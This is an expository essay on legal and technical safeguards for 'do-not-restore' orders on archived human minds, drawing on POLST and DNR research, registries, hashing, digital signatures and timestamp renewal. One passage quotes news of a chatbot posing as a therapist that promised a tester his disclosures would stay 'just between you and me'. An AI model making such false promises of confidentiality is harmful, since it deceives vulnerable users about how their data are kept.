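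So she would need a registry as well. Whoever issued her order would have to send it there, as Oregon's clinicians must, and the registry would pass it on to every custodian. The registry would have to track the location of every copy, which Oregon's never has to do for its patients, so each custodian would have to report every copy it made, received or destroyed.

An opt-out like Oregon's would be harder to justify for do-not-restore orders. A patient who opts out of Oregon's registry still has a paper form to show an ambulance crew, but if the woman opted out to keep her order secret from her son, the second company might never learn of it. It would be better to register every order and let only custodians search the registry.

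The custodian's software should search the registry automatically whenever someone enters a command to restore an archive. An ambulance crew has to remember to call Oregon's registry, and an engineer whose manager has approved a restoration might not think to look for an order. The software should display any order in full on the screen where the engineer enters the command. If the registry is out of service, the engineer should wait until it is working.

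Short labels could cause the same trouble as the yellow wristband. Suppose the first company labels an archive "on hold" when it has a do-not-restore order, while the second uses "on hold" for customers with unpaid storage bills. An engineer who moves from the second company to the first might see that the woman's account is paid up and clear the hold. Custodians would need to agree on one label that gives the reason in words, and treat it as a prompt to read the order.

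Crossing a border is more dangerous for an archive than for a patient. Oregon's forms seem to work in nearby states because professionals there are willing to honour them. Such willingness would not be enough to protect the woman, because a custodian who wanted to run her archive could send a copy to any country that did not recognise her order. Her home country's law would have to forbid that transfer.

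### When a custodian goes bankrupt

An archive may outlast the company that holds it. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The case gives some idea of what can happen to intimate data when the company holding it goes bankrupt, although the data were conversations rather than minds.

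Many users had treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me". State attorneys general say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

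The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states also set nine conditions for selling the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract for bidders.

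Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed a day earlier, to open the bidding for the app and its user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

On 2 December the company announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. User data would transfer with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner planned to keep running the service. Disney was to pay $20 million for other assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As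 of 5 December, both deals still needed approval from the court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

If the company holding the woman's archive failed in the same way, its promise never to run her would be weak protection, because the buyer could be a firm that had not existed when she signed. A legal duty on every custodian to follow her order would cover that firm too, so nobody would have to negotiate the order into a contract during a hurried sale. Before the archive changed hands, the registry should also have the name of someone at the new custodian who would be responsible for it.

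A licence like Disney's could leave a gap if a bankrupt custodian sold the archive to one firm and the right to use it to another. The second firm could argue that it was not a custodian, because the file had never been on its machines. The order would therefore have to bind anyone with the power to run the archive, wherever the file was stored.

Bidders might also leave her archive out of the purchase, because it would cost money to store and a company that sells restorations could earn nothing from it. The bankrupt company could not store it indefinitely. If custodians paid into a common fund for each archive they accept, a public institution could take over unwanted archives together with their orders. A university might take the woman's archive for the medical research she agreed to, but it would have to register as a custodian and accept the same order.

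## Checking that an order is authentic and belongs to this person

Suppose a company has bought the woman's archive from a bankrupt custodian and finds a do-not-restore order stored with it. Before relying on the order, its staff would need to know whether it came from an authorised issuer, whether it concerns the person whose mind is in the archive, and whether it expresses what she wanted. An order can pass one check and fail another. For example, a clerk can scan a genuine DNR order into the wrong patient's chart. The poker player's "D.N.R." tattoo was on the right man, but he wanted resuscitation.

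### Names, birth dates and four optional digits

A POLST form offers limited protection against forgery. The national form has spaces for the signature of a clinician with legal authority to sign and for that clinician's printed name, licence number and telephone number. A hospital doctor with a few minutes to spare can call and ask whether the form is genuine, but an ambulance crew has to accept the signature without checking it.

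The clinician fills in the patient's full name, date of birth and gender. The form also has space for the last four digits of the patient's social security number. National POLST makes these digits optional but recommends them to help match patients to forms. If two patients share a name and date of birth, the chance that their last four digits also match is about 1 in 10,000, assuming the digits are evenly distributed. The digits can't help if the patient left them blank, or is unconscious and carries nothing that shows the number.

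Copies, faxes and electronic versions are as valid as the original. This is sensible because staff often lose forms, but a photocopy can hide tampering. Nobody may alter a completed form (any change requires a new one), so correction fluid over a tick should make a doctor suspicious, but the doctor would not see it on a photocopy. The newest valid form replaces earlier ones, so a forger could also override a patient's current form by writing a later date on another.

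Few people have much to gain by forging a POLST form. But a company that could sell a restoration, or a son who wants his mother back, might have a strong motive to forge a document about the person's archive, and years to do it.

### Whether the order expresses what the person wanted

A genuine order in the right patient's chart may still be wrong, and researchers have tested for this by asking patients. Mirarchi, Juhasz and colleagues (2019), in *TRIAD XII*, looked for inpatients with DNR orders at a hospital in Erie, Pennsylvania, over 13 months. They obtained usable data on 101, whose average age was 76. All had a DNR order and eight also had a POLST form. The researchers interviewed the patient or, in 12 percent of cases, the patient's health care agent, usually within two days of admission. They compared the answers with the record:

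- 29 patients wanted CPR and 66 did not. The other six were unsure or gave no answer.
- 64 wanted a trial of treatment, even aggressive treatment, to see whether they would improve. Another 22 wanted every measure.
- A quarter of those who answered the question did not know they had a DNR order.
- For 44 percent, the order conflicted with their wishes (95 percent confidence interval roughly 34 to 54 percent). Doctors rescinded the DNR order for 38 percent of all the patients, and the remaining six conflicts needed further clarification.

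A DNR order allows every treatment except CPR, so the 64 patients who wanted a trial of treatment are not evidence of bad orders. The 29 who wanted CPR are much stronger evidence. The 44 percent figure is harder to interpret because it must include at least 15 patients who had not asked for CPR in the interview. Doctors rescinded the orders of at least nine of those 15.

Many of the conflicts seem to have arisen because nobody discussed the order with the patient, or because the patient did not remember the discussion. Of the 25 patients who did not know about their order, 22 disagreed with it, compared with 18 of the 64 who did know. Six of the eight patients with POLST forms had a conflict, but eight is too few to say much about POLST.

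The study used a convenience sample, the patients whom the researchers were able to enrol at one hospital. Mirarchi and colleagues did not test whether their questionnaire would produce the same answers twice, and they acknowledge that differences between interviewers could have influenced the replies. They interviewed no full-code patients, so they could not count those who would have refused CPR but had no order. They declare no conflict of interest, though they recommend patient videos of the kind that Mirarchi's company records.

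In a larger study with a better sample, *Factors associated with concordance between POLST orders and current treatment preferences*, Hickman, Torke and colleagues (2021) interviewed 275 people from 29 Indiana nursing homes who had signed a POLST form, 123 as residents and 152 as surrogates. The researchers selected residents at random, but only about half of the eligible people took part. A trained interviewer discussed the resident's condition, hopes and fears, explained the benefits and burdens of each treatment, and then asked which orders the person would choose now.

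The CPR order matched the current choice in 86 percent of cases, the general treatment order in 63 percent, and the artificial nutrition order in 67 percent. All three orders matched in only 44 percent. Among forms that refused CPR, artificial nutrition and everything beyond comfort care, all three matched in 68 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for the other forms.

The CPR order was wrong for 14 percent of people in Indiana and at least 29 percent in Erie. The gap isn't surprising, because everyone in the Indiana study had signed a form, while many of the Erie patients hadn't known there was an order. Hickman and colleagues had also found in an earlier analysis that orders were considerably more likely to match residents' wishes when the residents had POLST forms.

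A mismatch may mean that the form was wrong from the start or that the person later changed their mind. If changes of mind were the main cause, older forms should match less often, but the form's age made no significant difference. Hickman, Sudore and colleagues (2023) found in *POLST recall, concordance, and decision quality outcomes among nursing home residents* that only half of the same 275 people remembered the form or the conversation about it. Those who did were no more likely to have matching orders.

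Some mismatches could also come from the interview itself. Lovadini, Fukushima and colleagues (2019) tested this at a hospital in Brazil in *Evaluation of the Interrater Reliability of End-of-Life Medical Orders*. Two interviewers separately completed a POLST form with each of 64 patients or surrogates, on average two days apart, and the second interviewer did not see the first form. The CPR order differed for two people (3 percent, compared with 14 percent in Indiana), and at least one order differed for five (8 percent, compared with 56 percent in Indiana). The patients were different, but inconsistent interviewing seems unlikely to explain most of the Indiana mismatches.

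Weak preferences probably explain some of these mismatches. Only 57 percent of the Indiana participants with a mismatch wanted to update the form. Those who left it alone most often said they did not feel strongly or found it easier not to change it.

For the archived woman, the issuer would have to do this checking when she signs. The Brazilian study suggests having a second interviewer, who has not seen her answers, go through the form with her a few days later. The issuer would then sign only the lines on which both sets of answers agree. The draft form has seven lines, and judging by the POLST studies, people will be less consistent across a whole form than on its main question. She might be certain about full restoration but waver about partial simulation. The issuer could leave that line blank, which gives no permission under the draft form.

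### False matches among 100,000 archives

A company that takes over many archives at once would have to check them against the registry's orders. If it matches them by name and birth date, it will miss some orders because of misspellings and changed surnames, and attach others to the wrong people.

Even a small rate of false matches can cause a lot of trouble when few people have orders. Suppose the company holds 100,000 archives, and 2,000 of these have valid orders. Its check misses 5 percent of the valid orders and wrongly attaches an order to 0.5 percent of the other archives. These rates are invented, but they give the following result:

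| | Check attaches an order | Check attaches none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive has a valid order | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Archive has no order | 490 | 97,510 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,390 archives with an order attached, 490, or about one in five, should not have one. The share is this high despite an error rate of only 0.5 percent because that rate applies to 98,000 archives, while the check can find at most 2,000 real orders. If 20,000 of the archives had valid orders, the same check would find 19,000 of them and wrongly attach orders to only 400 others, so about one in fifty attached orders would be false.

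A second check could remove most of the false orders. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm 1,805 of the 1,900 real orders and only two or three of the 490 false ones. But its mistakes would be unrelated only if it used different information, because a second comparison of names and birth dates would again match strangers who share both. The company should also have a person look at any archive on which the two checks disagree. If it dropped those orders, it would lose another 95 real ones.

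Checking the 2,390 again would not find the 100 missed orders, which are among the 97,610 archives with no order attached. To find them, the company would need to run a different kind of check on every archive.

### How a hash identifies a file

A hash is a number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The checksums engineers use to check integrity work this way, but some are too simple to stop a forger. For example, one could number the letters from 1 to 26 and add them up. "Run" gives 18 + 21 + 14 = 53, but so does "urn", and a forger could easily find other words with the same total.

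A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a number, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of the hash's bits (its 0s and 1s). SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, so the number of possible hashes is 2^256, which has 78 digits. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, and two different files will practically never share a hash by accident.

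The issuer could therefore write the hash of the woman's archive into her order. Any custodian could calculate the hash of each file it holds and search the registry for that hash. Exact copies have the same hash, so the second company would find her order even if it had recorded her name wrongly. This check could also cover all 100,000 archives in the example, with almost no false matches.

A hash identifies a file but not the person it came from. If a technician mixed up two people's recordings on the day they were made, the order would list the hash of someone else's recording. Whoever made the recording would therefore need to sign a statement that the file with that hash came from the person named in the order. Two recordings of the same person would have different hashes, so the order should list both. It should also include the person's name and birth date so that unlisted recordings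 can be matched to them.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature shows who issued the order. A hash alone doesn't, because anyone can write a document and calculate its hash. The signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The issuer signs with the private key, which they keep secret, and publishes the public key so that others can check the signature.

RSA, one of the oldest methods, can be worked through with small numbers:

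1. The issuer chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with a second number, 3.
2. The issuer subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, 2 × 10 = 20. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20.
3. Suppose the order's hash is 4. The issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
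4. A custodian raises 16 to the third power, using the public key, which gives 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. That matches the order's hash, so the signature is valid.

If someone changes "forbid" to "allow" in the order, its hash changes, perhaps to 9, and the signature no longer matches. A forger also can't reuse the signature on another document, as one could with a photocopied signature on a POLST form. A custodian can check a copy as easily as an original, so the POLST rule that copies are valid would be much safer for a do-not-restore order.

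A valid digital signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. Custodians also need a trustworthy list of which public keys belong to authorised issuers, and issuers have to protect their private keys from theft. Even then, the signature cannot show that the woman understood what she was refusing.

### Following the archive through format conversions

Converting an archive to a new format changes its hash. A custodian that searched the registry for the new hash would find no order. The copy of the order attached to the archive would still contain the old hash, so it would appear to belong to a different file.

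A signed record of each conversion would repair the link. It would give the hash of the old file and the hash of the new one, the date, and the program that did the work. In the woman's case the history might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

| Year | Event | Old hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | First company records her | | 7f3a |
| 2038 | Second company converts its copy | 7f3a | b6d0 |
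| 2040 | She signs an order that names 7f3a | | |
| 2055 | First company converts its archive | 7f3a | c912 |
| 2075 | First company converts it again | c912 | 04be |

In 2080 an engineer at the first company calculates the hash of the current file and gets 04be. The 2075 record links 04be to the earlier hash c912, and the 2055 record links c912 to 7f3a, the hash named in the order. The second company's copy already had a different hash when she signed, but its 2038 record links that copy to 7f3a as well.

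The chain depends on the honesty of whoever signs each record. A custodian that wanted to escape the order could convert her archive without recording the conversion, or sign a record that linked the new file to someone who had wanted restoration. An independent inspector could detect the false link by running the same program on the old file and comparing hashes, if the program always gives the same output for the same input. This check requires the old file, which is another reason for the draft form's instruction to keep the original.

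An inspector cannot check a file's history if no record of it exists. The law would have to bar anyone from running such a file, rather than treat it as having no order. Otherwise a custodian could escape any order by losing the records.

### Why signatures weaken

The toy signature is worthless because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Current RSA keys are products of two primes, each about 300 digits long. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out that anyone can check a proposed answer by simple division. An RSA signature is therefore safe only while nobody can factor a number as large as the issuer's public key.

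The largest challenge number publicly factored stayed at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. The record was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, reached 862 bits but gave few details of the method, according to Scientific American. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for the GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors published in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

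RSA keys of 1,024 bits, once standard, are now uncomfortably close to being breakable. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who forged 1,024-bit signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years of computing, although their method works only on signatures without the padding that real systems normally add. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain out of reach of these attacks.

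An order has to last much longer than six years, though. A custodian in 2026 would have reason to doubt an order that an issuer signed in 2000 with a 1,024-bit key, even if it was genuine.

Large quantum computers would threaten longer RSA keys too, because they could factor numbers far faster than ordinary machines. Post-quantum signatures rely on other mathematical problems. ML-DSA, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

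Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

The new methods may also weaken. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack does not break the standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would need far more computing resources than earlier attacks, which were already impractical, but the group expects improvements to the attack soon. It advises people to keep adopting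 the standards at the highest security level they can manage, to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them quickly replace any one method.

An issuer could follow this advice by signing the woman's order twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. If custodians required both signatures, a forger would have to break both methods.

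### Renewing the proof

Even two signatures may not last a century. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard also known as RFC 4998, describes how to use timestamps to keep old signatures believable after the methods behind them fail. A timestamping authority takes the hash of a document, adds the date and signs the two together, which proves that the document existed by then. The authority's signature will also weaken, so someone has to obtain a new timestamp before that happens.

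For the woman's order, the renewal might go as follows:

1. In 2040 the issuer signs her order, and an authority timestamps it.
2. In 2055 cryptographers expect the 2040 methods to fail before long. The registry obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the order, its signature and the first timestamp.
3. In 2060 somebody breaks the 2040 methods. A forger can now produce a document in which the woman apparently consents to restoration, with a flawless signature and a timestamp from 2041.
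4. In 2080 a custodian compares the two documents. Her order has the 2055 timestamp, which proves that it existed before anyone could forge it. The forger's document has none, so the custodian rejects it.

A registry with 100,000 orders can cover them all with a single timestamp. It hashes each order, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it timestamps. This structure is called a hash tree. To prove that one order was included, the registry needs to produce only about 17 other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

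Gondrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of renewal. If only the timestamp's signature method is weakening, the registry timestamps the old timestamp without touching the documents. If the hash function used in the tree is weakening, someone must reread every document and calculate new hashes. This would be quick for the orders, but custodians would also have to reread every archive in full, because each order and conversion record identifies its archive by a hash. That counts as integrity checking, which the woman allowed. Very large archives could take a long time to reread, so custodians should start well before the old function fails.

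Renewal works only if it happens in time, and Gondrom and colleagues leave it to the archive's operator or the data's owner to watch for signs of weakness. The woman cannot do this, and a company that hoped to restore her might willingly let the proof lapse, so the registry should keep watch instead.

The registry might also learn of a weakness too late. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their discoveries before they told the public, but someone less scrupulous might tell nobody. That person could forge an old order, add it to the registry before the next renewal, and receive a valid new timestamp for it. The registry could prevent this by publishing the last hash of its tree every month, so that many outsiders held a copy. Adding a document to an earlier month would then change that month's hash, and it would no longer match the copies.

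If the registry misses a renewal anyway, this affects the proof of the woman's refusal but not the refusal itself. A POLST form does not expire, and her order should not either. The custodian should leave the archive inactive while the issuer looks for other evidence, such as the signed paper copy in its own files.

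## Reviewing and withdrawing an order

POLST forms have no expiry date. An ambulance crew may follow a form years after the patient signed it, which is safe only if somebody withdraws it when the patient's wishes change. A do-not-restore order could last far longer, and after the person who signed it died, nobody would have the same authority to withdraw it.

### The life of a POLST form

National POLST's model form stays in force until someone voids it or a newer valid form replaces it. Nobody can amend it, so a patient who wants to change one order must void the whole form and complete another. This is inconvenient, but it means emergency crews don't have to interpret crossed-out entries, and changing the CPR order can require changing the level of treatment too.

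Clinicians should review the form whenever the patient:

- moves to a different care setting or level of care
- has a substantial change in health
- changes primary clinician
- changes their mind about treatment or its goals

A clinician can see from the records that a patient has moved or become sicker, but usually has to ask whether the patient has changed their mind about the order. The main purpose of a review after a move is to ask that question.

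West Virginia, which calls its version POST, requires a review after every transfer to a new facility. According to the WV Center for End-of-Life Care's *Using the POST Form* (2026), the clinician in charge must then keep the form, replace it, or void it without replacing it. The state sets no review interval for patients who are not transferred.

For people in New York facilities for developmental disabilities, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Procedures governing do not resuscitate (DNR) orders* requires a physician to review an adult's non-hospital DNR order at least every 90 days. The order remains in effect if the physician misses the deadline.

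A new type of form need not cancel orders made on older ones. Massachusetts plans to move to an electronic registry for portable orders on 6 April 2027, but according to *MassPOLST FAQs*, the state will still honour orders made on its earlier forms.

### Voiding a form, and the copies that survive

Suppose the man with heart failure, whose form on the refrigerator says "No CPR", responds well to a new drug and decides that he wants CPR after all. On the National form, the steps are these:

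1. He destroys the paper form and tells his clinician.
2. The clinician notes in his record that the form is void and cancels the orders there.
3. The clinician notifies the registry, if the state has one.
4. The two of them discuss his treatment again and sign a new form.

The law makes it easy to start this process. In California, patients with capacity can revoke the form in any way that shows they intend to, according to the form in Alzheimer's Los Angeles' *Dementia Care Specialist Toolkit*. New York has a similar rule, which also requires the physician to try to retrieve the form and any DNR bracelet. Surrogates have less freedom. If a patient lacks capacity, the Nevada Division of Public and Behavioral Health lets a health care agent, a guardian or a minor's parent change the form, but other surrogates may void only a form they completed themselves.

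Oregon POLST Registry's *2023 Oregon POLST Form* (2023) tells people who are voiding a form to draw a line through the orders, write "VOID" and the date, and send a copy to the registry unless the patient has opted out. West Virginia keeps the voided form in the patient's medical record, and neither state tells people to destroy the paper.

Marking the form as withdrawn seems better than destroying it, because destroying it leaves no proof that the patient withdrew the order. If a patient tears up his form and never signs another, a photocopy at the nursing home still looks like a valid order. The rule that the newest form wins doesn't help, because the photocopy is now the newest form anyone can find. West Virginia suggests that nursing homes keep the original and send a pink copy to the hospital, in case the hospital loses the form. Extra copies help preserve the order while the patient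 wants it, but they could also lead staff to follow it after he has changed his mind.

Leftover or mistaken labels can misstate a patient's wishes. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Understanding Living Wills and DNR Orders* (2008) describes a patient who wore a blue DNR armband but had no DNR order in the chart. When staff asked, the patient said they wanted full code. MDedge reports that a hospital reused a folder without removing the previous patient's DNR sticker. McKnight's reports that a Minnesota nursing home resident who had signed a request for CPR died without receiving it. Investigators found that a "cheat sheet" in a binder wrongly listed him as refusing CPR. The home denied that the sheet had played any part, and one nurse said she had forgotten to check his status.

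A stray photocopy of a voided POLST form could mislead staff in the same way, although these cases did not involve voided forms. Another Pennsylvania report describes a case closer to that situation. A patient's heart stopped while the family was present, and staff began CPR at the family's request, then stopped when they noticed a limit in the patient's orders. The relatives said a doctor had already agreed to change the limit. The team came back, resumed CPR and revived the patient.

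### How long orders stand before death

Oregon's registry lets researchers compare the date on a form with the date of death. *Changes Over Time in the Oregon Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Registry* gives the median time between a person's last registered form and death from natural causes:

| Cause of death | Deaths in 2010–11 | Deaths in 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 5 weeks | 21 weeks |
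| Cancer | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Heart disease | 7 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Parkinson's disease | 6 weeks | 37 weeks |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementia | 9 weeks | 52 weeks |

Much of the increase is probably due to the registry getting older. It was still new in 2010, and health systems had no clear duty to search their files for older forms, so few people who died that year could have had an old form in it. In the later figures, which are more informative, about half of the registered people who died of dementia had not completed a new form for at least a year before they died.

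Zive, Fromme and colleagues (2015) examined how people's choices changed when they signed a new POLST form. Of 18,285 people with registered forms who died in 2010 and 2011, 11 percent had signed more than one in their last two years. They were more likely to refuse CPR and ask for comfort measures only on their final form than on earlier ones, though some asked for more treatment.

Between the two periods, however, the share of final forms requesting CPR rose from 7.5 to 12.8 percent. The registry's researchers suggest that POLST may have spread to people who want more treatment, or that hospices may have failed to register their patients' newest forms. They also suggest that people may have signed earlier and that nobody revisited the orders as they became sicker.

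The registry cannot settle this, because it does not record what people wanted on the day they died. Oregon tells clinicians not to resend a form if the patient's wishes are unchanged, so an order a doctor confirmed last week looks the same in the registry as one nobody has thought about for a year. The 89 percent of people with a single form may have been content with it, or nobody may have asked them. Turnbull and colleagues add that registries are unlikely to show how ill people were or whether their families supported the decision. Registries also do not show whether patients could speak for themselves in hospital.

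Medical records can also exaggerate a change of mind. *Charting the future*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, found that the share of hospital records listing a preference against resuscitation rose from 53 percent a year before death to 96 percent in the last six weeks. Entries of "unknown" fell from 34 percent to zero over the same period, so most of the rise could have come from doctors recording a preference where none had been listed.

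Studies that ask the same patients repeatedly avoid this problem. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 such studies, with 5,711 patients, in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions.

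The review may understate how stable preferences are. It counted a single change as instability even if the patient later changed back, and patients who answer more questions have more chances to answer one carelessly. It also included preferences about where to die, which a POLST form does not cover. Still, the reviewers advise preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on what patients wrote earlier. An archived person cannot follow this advice because they cannot make decisions while archived.

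Patients often revise POLST forms as they become sicker, but an inactive archive does not get sicker, so we cannot infer from the drift towards refusal in Oregon that people's views on restoration would change in the same way.

### Permanent, lapsing and reviewed orders

While the woman is alive, she can change her order as often as she likes. POLST forms can't be amended, and the same rule would suit her order. She would void the one she signed in 2040 and complete a new one, with the same interviews as before. An old backup might still have the 2040 version attached, so custodians should treat the registry's version as current.

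After her death, only the archive contains her memories, and waking it to ask would break the order. Anyone else who revised her order would be guessing what she wanted. A legislature could respond to this problem in at least three ways.

The order could be permanent. Her own decision would then be the last one, and a company could gain nothing by waiting for her relatives to die or lose interest. But she decided based on what was known in 2040, and a permanent order might hold her to a view she would have given up within a year. Custodians may also distrust an order that old. Relias Media's *Determine intent before following DNR orders* quotes Larkin asking how valid a crumpled paper in the attic of a patient's summer cottage can be.

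If a do-not-restore order lapsed every ten years unless the person who signed it renewed it, she would have to reconsider it while she still could. This has some value, since many people in the Indiana nursing home study had forgotten their forms. But she couldn't renew it after she died, so her refusal would end within ten years of her death. If a relative could renew it for her, the relative would be deciding. Living patients can also lose an order through inaction, as in a case discussed by AHRQ PSNet, where a surrogate agreed to suspend a patient's DNR order for surgery and nobody reinstated it afterward. New York's 90-day rule suggests a safer arrangement, in which she gets regular reminders but her order stays in force if she doesn't answer.

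The third possibility is to review the order after particular events, such as a sale to a new custodian or a new law on restored minds. A reviewer might find that the buyer never received the order, or that its wording does not cover a technique nobody had imagined in 2040. These problems are good reasons to hold reviews, but not to give the reviewer power to void the order.

That power would be dangerous because each review could void the order, even if earlier ones had upheld it, and she could be restored before anyone reconsidered. Suppose there are ten reviews in a century, each with an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly voiding the order. The chance that the order survives them all is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A company that wanted to restore her could also trigger extra reviews by selling the archive to its own subsidiaries.

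The order should therefore be permanent after her death. Reviews could correct how it is administered but not reverse her refusal. A reviewer could update a custodian's contact details or trace a missing copy. If a new technique did not fit any line on the form, the custodian would not be allowed to use it.

### When her reason no longer holds

Suppose the woman wrote on her order that she refused restoration because a hostile owner might run and mistreat her. By 2080 she has been dead for nearly thirty years. A public institution holds every copy of her archive, the law protects restored minds, and her granddaughter wants her back.

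A permanent order would still forbid restoration, perhaps for a reason that no longer applies. A lapsing order would have ended in the 2060s at the latest, on a date unrelated to the danger and possibly while the sort of company she feared still held the archive. A review when ownership changed would come at a relevant time, but the reviewer would have to decide whether her reason was a condition of the refusal or only an explanation of it.

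People often give one reason when they have several. A man might refuse CPR because he does not want his wife to nurse him, then keep the order after she dies because he has had enough of hospitals. He can tell his doctor this, but the archived woman can't explain her other reasons, so a reviewer who assumed that her one sentence covered them all might be badly wrong.

Beside the space for her reasons, the form could include the question "If this reason no longer applies, does your refusal still stand?" A blank should count as yes. If she answered no, someone without a stake in the archive would have to establish that the danger had passed, since a hostile owner would be unlikely to admit to being hostile. It would be hard to show that the danger would not return, because even a trustworthy institution might have to sell the archive later.

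If a person's do-not-restore order ended, her archive should stay inactive unless she had separately agreed to restoration, because ending a refusal does not amount to consent. By contrast, when a patient voids a POLST form without replacing it, clinicians go back to presuming consent to CPR. If a person would want to be restored under a better owner, the do-not-restore form should let her say so.

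### Proving that she withdrew the order

A patient who may be dying needs to be able to revoke a DNR order with a few words. New York protects staff who disregard an order because they believe in good faith that the patient has revoked it. For archives, such rules would make forgery too easy. In 2081 a company could produce a letter dated 2051, shortly before the woman died, saying that she had changed her mind, and then claim that it had believed the letter.

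The forger could use software to imitate her voice from old recordings. If a way to read memories existed, a custodian that broke her ban on reading hers could learn her passwords and private family stories, so no proof of withdrawal should depend on something she knew.

A genuine withdrawal can also come to light too late. She might write a letter and leave it in a drawer, where her son finds it ten years after the funeral. Or she might sign one when dementia had already taken her capacity, at the urging of a relative who wanted her back. Withdrawal should therefore require at least as much proof as the original order:

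1. An authorised issuer meets her in person, confirms her identity and capacity, and talks to her without relatives or the custodian's staff in the room. A second interviewer then repeats the conversation, as for the original order.
2. The issuer signs a withdrawal that identifies the exact order she is cancelling and lists any acts she now permits.
3. The registry records the withdrawal while she is alive, with a timestamp, and writes to her at an address it already had.
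4. Custodians wait 90 days before acting on it. She can stop the withdrawal during that time with a simple message.

The registry would accept no withdrawal after her death. This rule would block the company's letter, but also the genuine one in the drawer. Some people would remain bound by refusals they had abandoned, which is a real drawback. A court could hear late claims instead, but over a century it would receive skilful forgeries as well as honest letters, and eventually nobody who had known her would be alive to tell them apart. The strict rule seems better, provided that issuers will visit a dying person at short notice.

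If she dies during the 90 days, the withdrawal should still take effect when they end, because she has completed every step that depended on her. Copies of the old order will remain attached to her archive after that, so custodians would need to check the registry before refusing a restoration as well as before carrying one out. Otherwise, they could deny her the restoration she had asked for.

She should need much less proof to add a restriction. If she had allowed partial simulation and now wants to forbid it, custodians should stop it as soon as they hear from her and confirm her identity afterwards. If the message turns out to be a forgery, she is still alive to correct it.

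## Valid orders that are ignored or overridden

The woman's order could be genuine, current and in the registry, and somebody could still run her archive. Patients with valid orders also receive treatment they refused, which researchers call discordant care. It happens in at least three ways:

- Staff do not know about the order. Donald Tuohey had refused lifesaving treatment on a MOLST, New York's version of the POLST form. According to Freeman (2025), in *Defendant Hospital’s Emergency Room Personnel Were Unaware Plaintiff Had Executed a “MOLST”*, emergency staff who gave him chest compressions had not heard of it.
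- Staff know about the order but judge that it does not apply. A doctor might reason that a man who refused CPR because of his cancer was not thinking of a severe allergic reaction.
- Staff know that the order applies and act against it, like the Japanese ambulance crews who perform CPR because they believe the law requires it.

Better records would have helped Tuohey, and clearer wording might help the man with cancer, but neither will stop someone who understands the order and decides not to follow it.

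### Intensive care in two Seattle hospitals

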